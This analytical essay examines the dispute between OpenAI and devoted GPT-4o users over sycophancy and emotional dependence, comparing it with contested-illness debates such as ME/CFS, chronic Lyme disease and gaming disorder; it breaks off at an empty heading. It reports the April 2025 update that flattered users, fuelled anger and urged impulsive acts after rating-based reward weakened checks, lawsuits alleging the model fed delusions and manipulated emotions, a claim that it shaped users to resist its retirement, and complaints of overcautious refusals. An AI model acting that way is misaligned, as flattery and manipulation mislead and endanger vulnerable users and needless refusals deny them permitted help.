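# Disputed harms: how AI developers and devoted users disagree over sycophancy and dependence

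## The dispute over GPT-4o and the idea of a contested illness

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4o in May 2024 and used it as the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, for more than a year. Many users found it unusually warm. OpenAI withdrew one version for being too flattering, and later said that GPT-4o's successor was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Users campaigning under the hashtag #keep4o want the model back and reject the idea that their attachment to it is unhealthy. Medical sociologists have spent decades studying similar disputes, in which patients and doctors disagree about whether a condition exists. Concepts from this research help clarify the dispute over GPT-4o.

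Three terms are central to the dispute, and people often use them loosely. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the cost of accuracy or of the users' own interests. It is a property of the model, so a tester can look for it without knowing anything about a user's life. Reliance is regular use of a model for support or help, and the term does not imply a problem. Dependence is reliance that someone judges to have become compulsive, exclusive or damaging. The two sides disagree about whether that word fits the model's devoted users, the people with a lasting attachment to it. Sycophancy and dependence can also occur separately, since a person can use a flattering model and ignore the flattery, or depend on a model that never flatters.

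### From the April update to the last API versions

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, decided within two days that the model was misbehaving, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the model's sycophancy went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

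Training was part of the cause. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in the company's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' positive reaction.

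So users' approval helped to cause the problem and then to hide it, which is a good reason not to treat approval as proof that all is well. The episode is weaker evidence about GPT-4o in general, because ChatGPT ran the faulty version for only a few days and it is not clear that this is the version the campaigners miss. However, OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April.

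On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the complaints that filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some came from people whose work routines had broken, and others were personal. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". By that Sunday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies, and called the sudden removal a mistake.

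The next dispute was over whether users who selected GPT-4o were actually getting it. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Late that month, users noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that the system might switch models for individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted a user who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers", and reported that users could not turn the switching off. The charge of secrecy is partly right, because users could easily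 miss a switch in the middle of a conversation, but OpenAI had announced the plan weeks earlier.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the final time on 13 February, and it later confirmed the removal in its release notes. The company argued that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention sycophancy or unhealthy reliance among its reasons. Campaigners called the percentage misleading because most ChatGPT users are on the free plan and could not select the model. The campaign put the total number of users at roughly 800 million, which makes 0.1% about 800,000 people. Both sides could accept that number and still disagree about whether it is small.

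The campaign continued after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), follows it up to October 2026. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for the March 2025 version, which predates the sycophantic update, so that others could run it. Failing that, it asked OpenAI to promise not to delete the model. By 11 October, the main petition, which dates from April 2025, had 23,930 signatures, and a February petition for release under a research licence had 472. 量子位 observed that the campaigners were asking for less and less, and that OpenAI had not responded.

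Developers, meanwhile, could still use some versions of GPT-4o through the API, which connects other software to OpenAI's models. The oldest version, from May 2024, was due to end on 23 October 2026. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that OpenAI had switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 that day, and by mid-November the May 2024 version of GPT-4o was no longer on OpenAI's developer list of upcoming shutdowns. Two later versions remain available until 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced that date on 14 October, three months ahead, although its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. A complaint about the lack of required notice, posted on the OpenAI community forum on 30 October, looks justified under the published policy.

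Even these versions are not quite the model that people are mourning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) points out that OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT in February 2026 and has issued no fixed copy of the later GPT-4o.

Users have also become attached to other models, including some not made by OpenAI. According to Platformer, about 200 people attended a mock funeral in a San Francisco warehouse in August 2025 for Claude 3, a family of models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* on 24 November that users were mourning that model too.

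### What each side claims

OpenAI's claim is narrower than its opponents sometimes make it. In OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which it published after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, the company wrote that GPT-5 had made "meaningful improvements" in avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" and in reducing sycophancy. It also reported that poor responses in mental health emergencies had become more than 25% less common than with GPT-4o. That percentage covers emergencies only, and the company gave no figure for reliance. It said it was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries. It did not name a disorder, say how many people relied on the model unhealthily, or say that the campaigners were among them. (It later wrote a definition of emotional reliance, which belongs with the problem of defining the harm.)

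Individual critics went further. Wu documents that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes the reasoning of a critic it names as Terre. He argued that training on human feedback had made GPT-4o prone to emotional mirroring and to reinforcing delusions. He also saw the passionate movement to save the model as evidence of the problem, because the model had shaped its users into resisting its retirement. A model could influence its users in this way, but the argument treats the campaigners' disagreement as further evidence for the claim they dispute. If silence would also be taken as a sign that users did not mind losing the model, no response from them could count against the theory.

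The #keep4o movement set out its case in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), three days before GPT-4o's retirement. The release rejects the descriptions "excessively flattering" and "emotionally dangerous", and says that framing the model's support as "addiction" or "delusion" is a dangerous mischaracterization. It describes GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge", an accessibility aid that neurodivergent people (those with autism or ADHD, for example) use to organise their thoughts and save energy for the rest of life. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* argues that the model worked as assistive technology under the Americans with Disabilities Act and that supporters should file complaints with the Department of Justice. The Decoder reported similar grievances from neurodivergent users and people under stress, who had encountered more blocked content and overcautious replies to neutral statements.

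The campaigners also ran their own survey of 604 people, in which 75% reported more real-world human connection and 1% reported worse social outcomes. Among those who used the model for accessibility, 47% said their therapists viewed the use positively, and none reported a negative view. These figures are evidence that some people value the model for reasons other than flattery. They cannot show how GPT-4o affected its users in general, because a survey run by a campaign to save the model is unlikely to reach people it hurt or people who lost interest. The therapists' opinions are also second-hand. Independent studies of what campaigners write have their own problems with whose testimony they collect.

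The campaign's second argument is about trust, and it does not depend on whether the model did anyone good. OpenAI launched GPT-4o with a demonstration of a warm, conversational assistant, and Altman posted one word that day, "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. The campaigners ask why the company first sold this bond and then treated it as a danger. They say Altman had promised "plenty of advance notice" of any retirement, but users got 15 days. The 15-day figure matches the dates. In the release, the campaigners also allege a deliberate scheme to keep subscribers over the holidays, but they offer little evidence beyond the order of events.

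The campaigners are also answering several opponents at once. OpenAI did not use the words "addiction", "delusion" or "psychosis" in the statements above, and the release itself traces "AI psychosis" to press coverage. A devoted user may be right to reject a diagnosis of psychosis and still be using a sycophantic model.

### Disease, illness and who gets to name them

Conrad and Barker (2010), in *The Social Construction of Illness*, review fifty years of sociological research on how conditions get their names and meanings. They start by distinguishing disease, the biological condition, from illness, its social meaning. Illness can cause harm separate from the disease, and some people with epilepsy find the stigma harder to manage than the seizures. The sociologist Eliot Freidson, whom they quote, argued that a physician's diagnosis changes how other people treat the patient, regardless of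 the patient's biological condition.

Medicalization is the process by which people come to treat a behaviour or experience as a medical problem. Sociologists study who pushes for the change and who gains from it, and they point out that a medical definition can work as a form of social control by setting out how people ought to behave. A condition can be medicalized and still be real. Conrad and Barker accept that bodily conditions occur naturally, but argue that people have to decide, and often bargain over, which ones count as diseases. If a critic shows that a label suits a company's interests, that is a reason to examine the evidence for the label more closely, but it does not settle whether the label is accurate.

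Conrad and Barker define a contested illness as one whose sufferers claim to have a specific disease that many physicians do not recognise as distinctly medical. Their examples include chronic fatigue syndrome, fibromyalgia and multiple chemical sensitivity. Doctors can find no known physical abnormality behind the symptoms, so they, the public and sometimes the sufferers themselves wonder whether the trouble is "all in their heads". Because of this doubt, some insurers refuse to pay, sufferers seldom receive disability benefits even when they meet the criteria, and research money is scarce. Patients who want proof that their symptoms are real may also press for expensive and unnecessary tests.

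The #keep4o campaign reverses this definition. Here experts, or a company that consults them, say that something is wrong, and the people they describe reject the diagnosis. Conrad and Barker note that many deaf people oppose cochlear implants because they regard deafness as a cultural identity with its own language, while medicine treats it as a defect. The campaigners likewise say that what others call dependence is access. They also say that disabled users often avoided ChatGPT during crises to escape its safety interventions, much as obese women in a study that Conrad and Barker cite put off gynaecological examinations because of how doctors treated them. If that is right, the interventions drive away some of the people they are meant to protect.

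The comparison with medicine is weaker here because a doctor who diagnoses a patient usually didn't create the cause of the illness. OpenAI built the model, sold access to it, described its risk, and then withdrew the model while facing lawsuits over it. The company had reasons to understate the harm, because of its liability, and reasons to overstate it, because a safety argument makes an unpopular retirement easier to defend.

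### People who say that a chatbot injured them

Other users make the opposite complaint, and they fit Conrad and Barker's definition much more directly, because they say a chatbot seriously harmed them and have to persuade others to believe it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, date an early sign to March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in November, which 量子位 summarises as alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations.

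In these cases there is often little doubt that the person is ill, and the argument is about the cause. Platformer recounts a New York Times investigation of a man who spent 300 hours talking with ChatGPT and briefly believed he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, a familiar diagnosis. It is uncertain whether the chatbot brought the episode on, made an existing one worse, or was merely where the symptoms appeared. Of the classic contested illnesses, multiple chemical sensitivity is probably the closest, since its sufferers also blame an outside agent and doctors doubt the link.

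The two disputes concern the same products, and often the same qualities in them. A model that responds to a user's mood late at night may steady one person and feed another's delusion. Reports of harm and reports of help can therefore both be true, of different people and perhaps of one person at different times. The two groups conflict when either speaks for all users, or when a company has to choose one default model for everybody.

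Neither group's numbers show how common the harm is. Platformer also cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online, which found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. People chose which conversations to post, so that count can't be used to estimate the share of all users affected. On the other side of the dispute, the 23,930 people who signed the petition also selected themselves, so their number can't be used to estimate that share either.

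A developer, researcher or regulator who wants to do more than pick a side has to establish whether there is any harm, using a definition that could turn out to apply to no one. If there is harm, they need to know who suffers it, how often, and whether the model causes it or attracts people who were already in difficulty. They also have to decide how much evidence justifies which action, since a warning inside a long conversation is a far smaller burden on a contented user than losing the model.

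## How earlier disputes over illness and diagnosis were settled

Five earlier disputes over illness and diagnosis help in understanding the dispute over GPT-4o because they ended in different ways. Two concern contested illnesses, ME/CFS and chronic Lyme disease. In the other three, people rejected a diagnosis. Gay activists denied that homosexuality was a mental disorder, a group of scholars opposed a new diagnosis for people who cannot control their gaming, and members of some online communities present anorexia as a way of life. In several of these disputes, both sides were partly right.

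### ME/CFS and the changed definition of recovery

People with ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome) are severely exhausted, and exertion makes them worse. No test can confirm the diagnosis. In 2007 England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatment, recommended treating mild and moderate cases with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy, and graded exercise therapy (GET), in which patients gradually increase their activity. PACE, the largest trial of these therapies, based both on the theory that patients had no major continuing disease but were unfit from inactivity and mistook the normal effects of exertion for symptoms. Many patients rejected the theory and said that exercise had harmed them.

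The PACE researchers randomly assigned 641 adults with chronic fatigue syndrome to specialist medical care alone or to that care plus cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), graded exercise therapy (GET) or pacing, in which patients try to stay within their energy limits. *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2013) reported that 22% of patients given CBT or GET had recovered after a year, against 8% with pacing and 7% with medical care alone.

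The researchers had changed what "recovered" meant. The protocol they published in 2007 required a score of at least 85 out of 100 on a questionnaire about physical function. The 2013 paper required only 60. People needed a score of 65 or less to enter the trial, so someone could join at 65, fall to 60 and still pass this part of the test. The researchers also relaxed the fatigue threshold and accepted patients who felt "much better" overall, where the protocol had required "very much better".

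They justified the lower score by saying that about half of working-age people would miss a threshold of 85. So they took the average for English adults, 84, and subtracted one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), which was 24, to get 60. That calculation works for scores that cluster evenly around an average, but on this questionnaire most healthy people score near the top, and a minority with very low scores pulls the cut-off down. In *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) reported that the normal range was, if anything, narrower than researchers had believed, once one left out very old and chronically ill people and used suitable statistics.

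This team of patients and academics could check the trial because one of them, Alem Matthees, had requested the data under freedom of information law. Queen Mary University of London refused. *University ordered to disclose clinical trial data to a third party*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the university's argument that a "motivated intruder" might identify participants. A tribunal found this implausible for anonymised scores and ordered the university to release the data. In *Tribunal orders release of PACE Trial data*, Eliot Smith (2016) called the ruling a defining moment for patients.

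Wilshire and colleagues found that, under the protocol's definition, 7% of the CBT group and 4% of the GET group had recovered, compared with 3% of those who had medical care alone. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The trial's researchers had also loosened the definition of overall improvement, the trial's main outcome. In 2011 they reported that 59% of the CBT group, 61% of the GET group and 45% of those with medical care alone had improved. Under the original definition, the figures were 20%, 21% and 10%.

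Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), three of the PACE researchers, replied in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* that the trial's oversight committees had approved the changes to the main outcomes before anyone analysed the data. They also said that the critics had corrected too severely for multiple comparisons. The more comparisons a trial makes, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance, so statisticians require stronger evidence for each one. The critics corrected for the six comparisons in the protocol, so a result needed a p-value below 0.008. The improvement results for CBT (p = 0.015) and GET (p = 0.010) both failed that test, but would have passed with the correction for two comparisons that the PACE researchers prefer.

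The PACE researchers have a reasonable case on improvement, since twice as many people improved with either therapy even under the stricter definition. Their case on recovery is much weaker. They say they prefer their own definition partly because it gives rates closer to earlier studies and to their clinical experience, but that amounts to choosing a measure by its results. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial*, argue that researchers are bound by their protocol, whereas the PACE team treats it as open to revision.

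It is also unclear how much the improvement meant. Participants knew which therapy they were getting, and the CBT manual described CBT to them as "a powerful and safe treatment". Sharpe and colleagues reply that participants had found pacing at least as credible beforehand, yet pacing did worst. Still, measures that didn't rely on patients' own ratings changed very little. Neither CBT nor GET improved fitness, working days or the number of people on benefits, and after a year the GET group walked about 30 metres further in six minutes than people who had medical care alone.

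NICE revised its guideline during this argument. It received 4,037 comments on the draft from 74 organisations (NICE, 2021), then paused publication to talk to the professional and patient groups. The final guideline, *Myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome*, tells clinicians not to offer exercise programmes with fixed increases and to present CBT as support rather than a cure. The committee restricted exercise partly because of the harms patients had described in qualitative research.

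Three clinicians had resigned from the committee before NICE published the guideline. White, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*, accused NICE of eight departures from good practice, including giving patient surveys and qualitative studies more weight than trials when it judged harm. A meta-analysis of ten trials had found that people given graded exercise therapy (GET) were no more likely to withdraw from treatment or to rate their health as worse. The PACE trial is less reassuring than these critics suggest, since 8% of its GET group had a serious adverse event, such as a hospital stay, compared with 4% of those given medical care alone. The critics also said that NICE had wrongly described GET as using fixed increases in exercise, when therapists in the trials negotiated each increase with the patient. Barry, Kelley and colleagues,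 in *NICE guideline on ME/CFS*, replied for NICE that the critics had misread the guideline or its process. *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* argues from the trial's manual that the increases were fixed.

The trial results and the patients' reports of harm may both be accurate. PACE carefully supervised people who could attend a clinic, while survey respondents may have been sicker or had cruder versions of the therapy. The surveys can't show how often exercise harms people, but they were a good reason for caution about a treatment with such modest benefits.

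Newer evidence about causes favours the patients. DecodeME (2025), a genetic study of 15,579 people with ME/CFS and 259,909 without it, found eight regions of DNA that differed between the groups. The likely genes include some involved in the response to infection, and none relate to depression or anxiety. These findings make it harder to argue that fear and lack of fitness explain the condition. They don't show that CBT can't help, because a therapy may ease an illness without addressing its cause. They also don't provide a diagnostic test, because many healthy people carry the same variants.

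The argument over chronic fatigue syndrome isn't over. Cochrane, which publishes influential reviews of medical evidence, announced in *Update on 'Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome'* that it had dropped a promised update of its exercise review. The blog Absolutely Maybe objected that keeping the old review in circulation favours one side. Patients have gained influence over professional guidance. Langford (2026), in *British Psychological Society ME/CFS Guidelines September 2026 Update*, reports that patients want the society's guidelines to recognise a biological illness that psychological methods can't cure. Although a survey is a good way to find out what patients want from psychologists, it is a poor way to establish what causes an illness.

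### Chronic Lyme disease and the placebo group

Ticks spread Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that doctors treat with a short course of antibiotics. Some patients still have pain, fatigue and trouble concentrating long after treatment. Many of them, supported by a minority of doctors, believe that the infection persists and that they need months of further treatment, but most specialists disagree.

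Some early results seemed to support the patients. *Post-Treatment Lyme Disease Syndrome* describes a study from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s in which 80–90% of patients were cured or significantly improved after three to six months of an antibiotic. But the study had no placebo group. Doctors also continued treatment until symptoms cleared or improved substantially, which will make almost any treatment look successful if symptoms come and go.

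Klempner and colleagues (2001), in *Two controlled trials of antibiotic treatment in patients with persistent symptoms*, gave 90 days of antibiotics or matching placebos to 78 patients with antibodies to the Lyme bacterium and 51 without. The antibiotics did not help, and NIAID, a US government agency, reported the result to doctors in an alert titled *Chronic Lyme Disease Symptoms Not Helped by Intensive Antibiotic Treatment*. Critics objected that the participants had been ill for an average of 4.7 years and had already taken an average of three courses of treatment, so the trials provided little evidence about people at an earlier stage. That objection is fair, but the trials did study the people most likely to ask for another course, those still ill after several.

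*Randomized Trial of Longer-Term Therapy for Symptoms Attributed to Lyme Disease* (Berende, ter Hofstede, Vos and colleagues, 2016) describes a later, larger Dutch trial in which 280 patients received two weeks of an intravenous antibiotic, followed by twelve weeks of one of two oral treatments or a placebo. Balbi's *Could Longer-Term Antibiotic Treatment Benefit Lyme Disease Patients?* reports that after 14 weeks, average quality-of-life scores were 35.0 and 35.6 in the treatment groups and 34.8 in the placebo group. All three groups had improved, so a doctor who gave everyone the longer course would have seen patients getting better and might well have credited the drugs.

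Every participant had the first two weeks of treatment, so the trial can't show whether those two weeks helped. It does show that the extra twelve weeks caused side effects and had no measurable benefit. The German Dermatology Society's guideline *Cutaneous Lyme borreliosis* notes that 18.6% of the patients on one of the drugs became unusually sensitive to light, and that quality of life stayed below that of the general population in every group. The patients were right that they were still unwell, but the trials did not support the remedy they favored.

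### Homosexuality and the blind ratings

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in the first edition of its diagnostic manual (1952) and as a "sexual deviation" in the second (1968). Much of the evidence came from men in psychiatric treatment or in prison, so it overrepresented men in trouble.

For *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (1957), the psychologist Evelyn Hooker recruited 30 gay men who were not in therapy, many through a gay rights organisation, and matched them with 30 heterosexual men by age, intelligence and education. The men took projective tests, such as describing what they saw in inkblots, and experts rated each man's psychological adjustment without knowing his sexual orientation. The experts rated about two thirds of each group as average or better. When they tried to identify the gay man in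 matched pairs using the inkblot tests, they did no better than chance.

Hooker's study can't show that gay and heterosexual men had equal rates of mental illness, because its sample was small and hand-picked, and later psychologists have come to doubt that inkblots reveal much about anyone. But psychiatrists had claimed that homosexuality was pathological in itself, and a few dozen well-adjusted gay men are enough to count against a claim that allows no exceptions. The profession also used inkblot tests itself, and its experts could not find the supposed disorder with them.

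Little changed for thirteen years. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets* compares the APA's decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder with the reclassification of Pluto. It attributes the decision to protests at the association's annual conventions from 1970 onwards rather than to any single discovery. The protests forced a debate, and *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) describes how the association then compared theories that treated homosexuality as pathological with theories that treated it as normal. Its committee also had to define mental disorder. According to *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, the committee concluded that disorders regularly cause distress or generally impair social functioning, and that homosexuality by itself does neither.

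The APA's board removed the diagnosis on 15 December 1973. Psychoanalysts objected, and the association put the decision to its members. *The weight of harm* reports that 58% of the 10,000 who voted supported the board. The members were voting partly on how to define a disorder, which evidence alone can't decide. To the extent that the question was scientific, opponents could fairly say that a vote does not settle it.

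The association also kept part of the old view. *Using the Generic Model of Psychotherapy to Develop a Culturally-Sensitive Approach* recounts that the association introduced a diagnosis called egodystonic homosexuality, for people distressed by their own orientation, and that the diagnosis lasted until 1987. Psychiatrists now attribute much of that distress to discrimination. The activists were right about both this diagnosis and the original one.

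### Gaming disorder, where nothing has settled the argument

The American Psychiatric Association proposed a provisional diagnosis of internet gaming disorder in 2013, and the World Health Organization (WHO) formally adopted gaming disorder in 2019 (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025, *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*). The ICD-11, the current edition of the WHO's classification of diseases, defines the disorder as covering people who, over at least 12 months, can't control their gaming, put it before other interests and continue despite the harm. *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* describes the four years of consultation that led to this definition.

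While the WHO was still consulting, Espen Aarseth and colleagues published *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder proposal* (2017). They argued that the research was poor, that the criteria borrowed too heavily from gambling and drug addiction, and that researchers did not agree on the symptoms. They also feared that a formal diagnosis would feed a moral panic and stigmatise millions of people who play a lot without trouble. Several groups of clinicians replied that patients were already asking for help and that a diagnosis would make it easier to treat them. Joël Billieux and colleagues answered the worry about healthy players by arguing that heavy play alone would not qualify if the definition required real impairment in someone's life.

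The WHO's definition includes such a requirement, which deals with part of the objection but can't fix the underlying research. Musetti and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether the diagnosis is valid and works across cultures. *Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder* raises another difficulty, that gaming ranges from ordinary to harmful play without an obvious break. No single study has had the effect of Hooker's ratings or the Lyme trials. The clinicians are right that some people are in trouble, but it is less certain that gaming is the disorder, since some of those people may be playing to escape depression or loneliness.

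Unusually, scholars and gaming companies led the opposition to the label, so the people it describes were absent from much of the argument. The companies had a commercial interest in rejecting it.

### Communities that defend anorexia

Anorexia nervosa is a reason not to believe every group that rejects a diagnosis. *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing* describes an online movement, often called "pro-ana", that promotes anorexia as a lifestyle choice. Members share photographs to inspire one another, give advice on extreme weight loss, and encourage each other to continue. But in *Mortality Rates in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa and Other Eating Disorders* (2011), Jon Arcelus and colleagues combined earlier studies and estimated about five deaths a year for every 1,000 patients, nearly six times the expected rate.

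Psychiatrists treat a patient's failure to recognise the danger of a very low weight as a possible symptom of anorexia. The argument against the #keep4o campaigners similarly treats their protest as evidence of the harm they deny. But the diagnosis of anorexia does not depend on the patient's denial. A doctor can weigh the patient, check her heart and test her blood, and any of these could show that a thin person is healthy.

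There is less evidence on whether the websites make people worse. *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females*, a systematic review, included only 12 studies. *Inducing Behavioral Change in Seekers of Pro-Anorexia Content Using Internet Advertisements* summarises research that links visits to lower self-esteem and more restricted eating, but also to feelings of support and belonging. People who already have an eating disorder are more likely to look for these sites, so some of the harm may have begun before they visited. *'You Are Not Alone, We've Got You'* raises the same possibility about isolation. Users of these forums seem reluctant to form relationships offline, but some may have withdrawn from friends before they started using the forums.

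Some feminist writers defend pro-anorexia sites as places where people can resist stigma, and *ProAna Worlds* examines the tendency to medicalise and moralise about them. These writers may be right that members find company there they can't find elsewhere. But members can find comfort there and still have a dangerous illness, and those who say they are not ill are wrong.

### How such groups form, and what they win

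Dumit (2006), in *Illnesses you have to fight to get*, studied years of newsgroup postings by Americans with chronic fatigue syndrome or multiple chemical sensitivity. The patients described insurers and agencies refusing them care because they lacked biological facts to prove their illness. When new facts appeared, the institutions could always reply that the science remained uncertain. In Dumit's account, repeated refusals turned scattered patients into a group that kept a shared record of the refusals and worked out tactics together.

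Devoted users of GPT-4o have done something similar, although they are trying to get rid of a label. They compared notes when other models began answering their messages, and they kept records of what OpenAI had promised. A company that answers complaints vaguely should expect users to gather evidence in this way.

*Embodied health movements* (2004), by the sociologist Phil Brown and colleagues, describes movements that start from people's experience of their own bodies, challenge established medical knowledge, and often work with scientists to produce more of it. AIDS activists are the best-known example. ME/CFS patients also fit the description well, since they helped reanalyse PACE and a patient representative helped run DecodeME. Pro-anorexia communities draw on bodily experience and challenge medical knowledge, but have few scientific partners. #keep4o also has little collaboration with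 scientists, and its press release relies on a survey that the campaign ran itself.

Brown's account helps to explain why some movements get a hearing, but it doesn't show whether they are right. A group can change the law even when it is mistaken about its treatment. Connecticut and several other American states, for example, passed laws to protect doctors who prescribe long courses of antibiotics for Lyme disease, even though the trials had found no benefit.

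### What separated the outcomes

Two features help distinguish the groups that were right from those that were wrong. One is whether anyone obtained a result that neither side could influence and that could have gone against either of them. The other, which matters most for rejected diagnoses, is whether the harm would remain if everyone else stopped disapproving. Strength of feeling doesn't distinguish the groups, since Lyme patients and gay activists were both organised, angry and distrustful of doctors. Professional consensus is also a poor guide, since it was wrong about homosexuality and right about anorexia.

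| Dispute | A result that neither side could steer? | Harm apart from others' disapproval? |
|---|---|---|
| ME/CFS | Partly: recovery under the original protocol, and the genetic findings | Yes |
| Chronic Lyme disease | Yes: placebo-controlled trials | Yes |
| Homosexuality | Yes: ratings by experts who did not know the men's orientation | No |
| Gaming disorder | Not yet | Probably for some players, but the cause is disputed |
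| Anorexia | Yes: body weight, medical complications and deaths | Yes |

The first feature explains fairly well how far each dispute was resolved. The PACE researchers had set a standard for recovery in their original protocol, before they knew the results, and by that standard the results went against them. The benefits and harms of exercise are still disputed, and the evidence on them is largely patients' own ratings and reports. The dispute over homosexuality shows that a good result isn't enough, because it took the protests as well as Hooker's study to get the APA to act.

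The second feature separates homosexuality from anorexia. Much of the distress that psychiatrists saw in gay patients came from how others treated them, whereas starvation damages the heart whatever anyone thinks of it. The test is harder to apply to gaming. A student who fails his exams because he plays all night has suffered a real loss, but a parent's alarm can make a harmless hobby look like an impairment. Five cases examined with hindsight can't prove a general rule, and someone who chose different cases might find other features.

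The first test is a problem for both sides of the GPT-4o dispute, because neither OpenAI nor the campaign has published a result about reliance that it could not have steered. Under the second test, a user who is ashamed because strangers mock her attachment has been harmed by the mockery. If she has stopped seeing her friends or spent money she needed for rent, she would have been harmed even without the mockery, but someone would still need to find out whether the model caused that harm.

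### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Unlike an AI developer, a doctor examines a particular person, owes that person a duty of care and can lose her licence for neglecting it. Nobody examined the campaigners, and OpenAI's statement about unhealthy reliance describes a pattern among users, not the condition of any one of them. Users who hear it as a diagnosis give it more authority than it has, though the company invites that reading by using the language of health.

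OpenAI makes GPT-4o, so its position is closer to a gaming company's than to a clinic's. But gaming companies fought the diagnosis that threatened their product, whereas OpenAI raised the concern itself, about a model it was replacing. A company loses little by admitting a fault in a model it wants customers to leave. Because OpenAI's subscriptions still depend on people coming back, applying the same definition to the models it currently sells, and publishing the results, would be better evidence of good faith.

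Matthees could force a university to release the PACE results because freedom of information law covers public bodies. It does not cover OpenAI, which alone knows how its users as a whole behaved with GPT-4o. Lawsuits may bring out some records, but only for the people involved in them. Even if OpenAI were willing to release its data, the data would be harder to anonymise than the PACE results. The tribunal allowed the release of rows of scores without direct identifiers, but conversations with a chatbot contain names, workplaces and accounts of marriages, and removing the names would often leave the person recognisable.

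The last difference is what the label offers the person who receives it. The sociologist Talcott Parsons described a "sick role", in which society excuses ill people from ordinary duties and doesn't blame them for their condition, provided that they try to get well. This role is much of what ME/CFS patients are fighting for, along with treatment, benefits and research money. Someone who fits OpenAI's description gets none of this. There is no recognised treatment, no employer will grant sick leave for it, and the practical consequence has been losing the model. One reason doctors give for doubting patients with a contested illness is that they stand to gain from a diagnosis. Devoted users would only lose by accepting the label, so most of them would probably reject it whether or not it was accurate.

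## Defining the harm

Devoted users have reason to reject the word "dependence" whether or not it fits them, so a usable definition cannot rest on whether people accept the label. It must also distinguish harm, meaning the outcome for the person, from sycophancy and reliance.

OpenAI lists sycophancy and emotional reliance as separate areas of work, but the public argument often treats sycophancy, reliance and harm as the same thing. Evidence about one is not evidence about the others. For example, a campaigner who argues that GPT-4o can't have been sycophantic because it helped her is using evidence about herself to answer a question about the model.

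Researchers can define a harm so that the claim "some users fit this definition" could turn out to be false. To do this, they need to use signs that other people can observe and set the thresholds before they look at the data. The PACE team's change to its definition of recovery shows why the order matters. "Unhealthy attachment" fails this standard because a critic can call any attachment unhealthy. A better definition is "attachment that has made the user lose sleep, work, money or friends", because a researcher might look for those losses and not find them.

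### "AI psychosis", a label that spread before its definition

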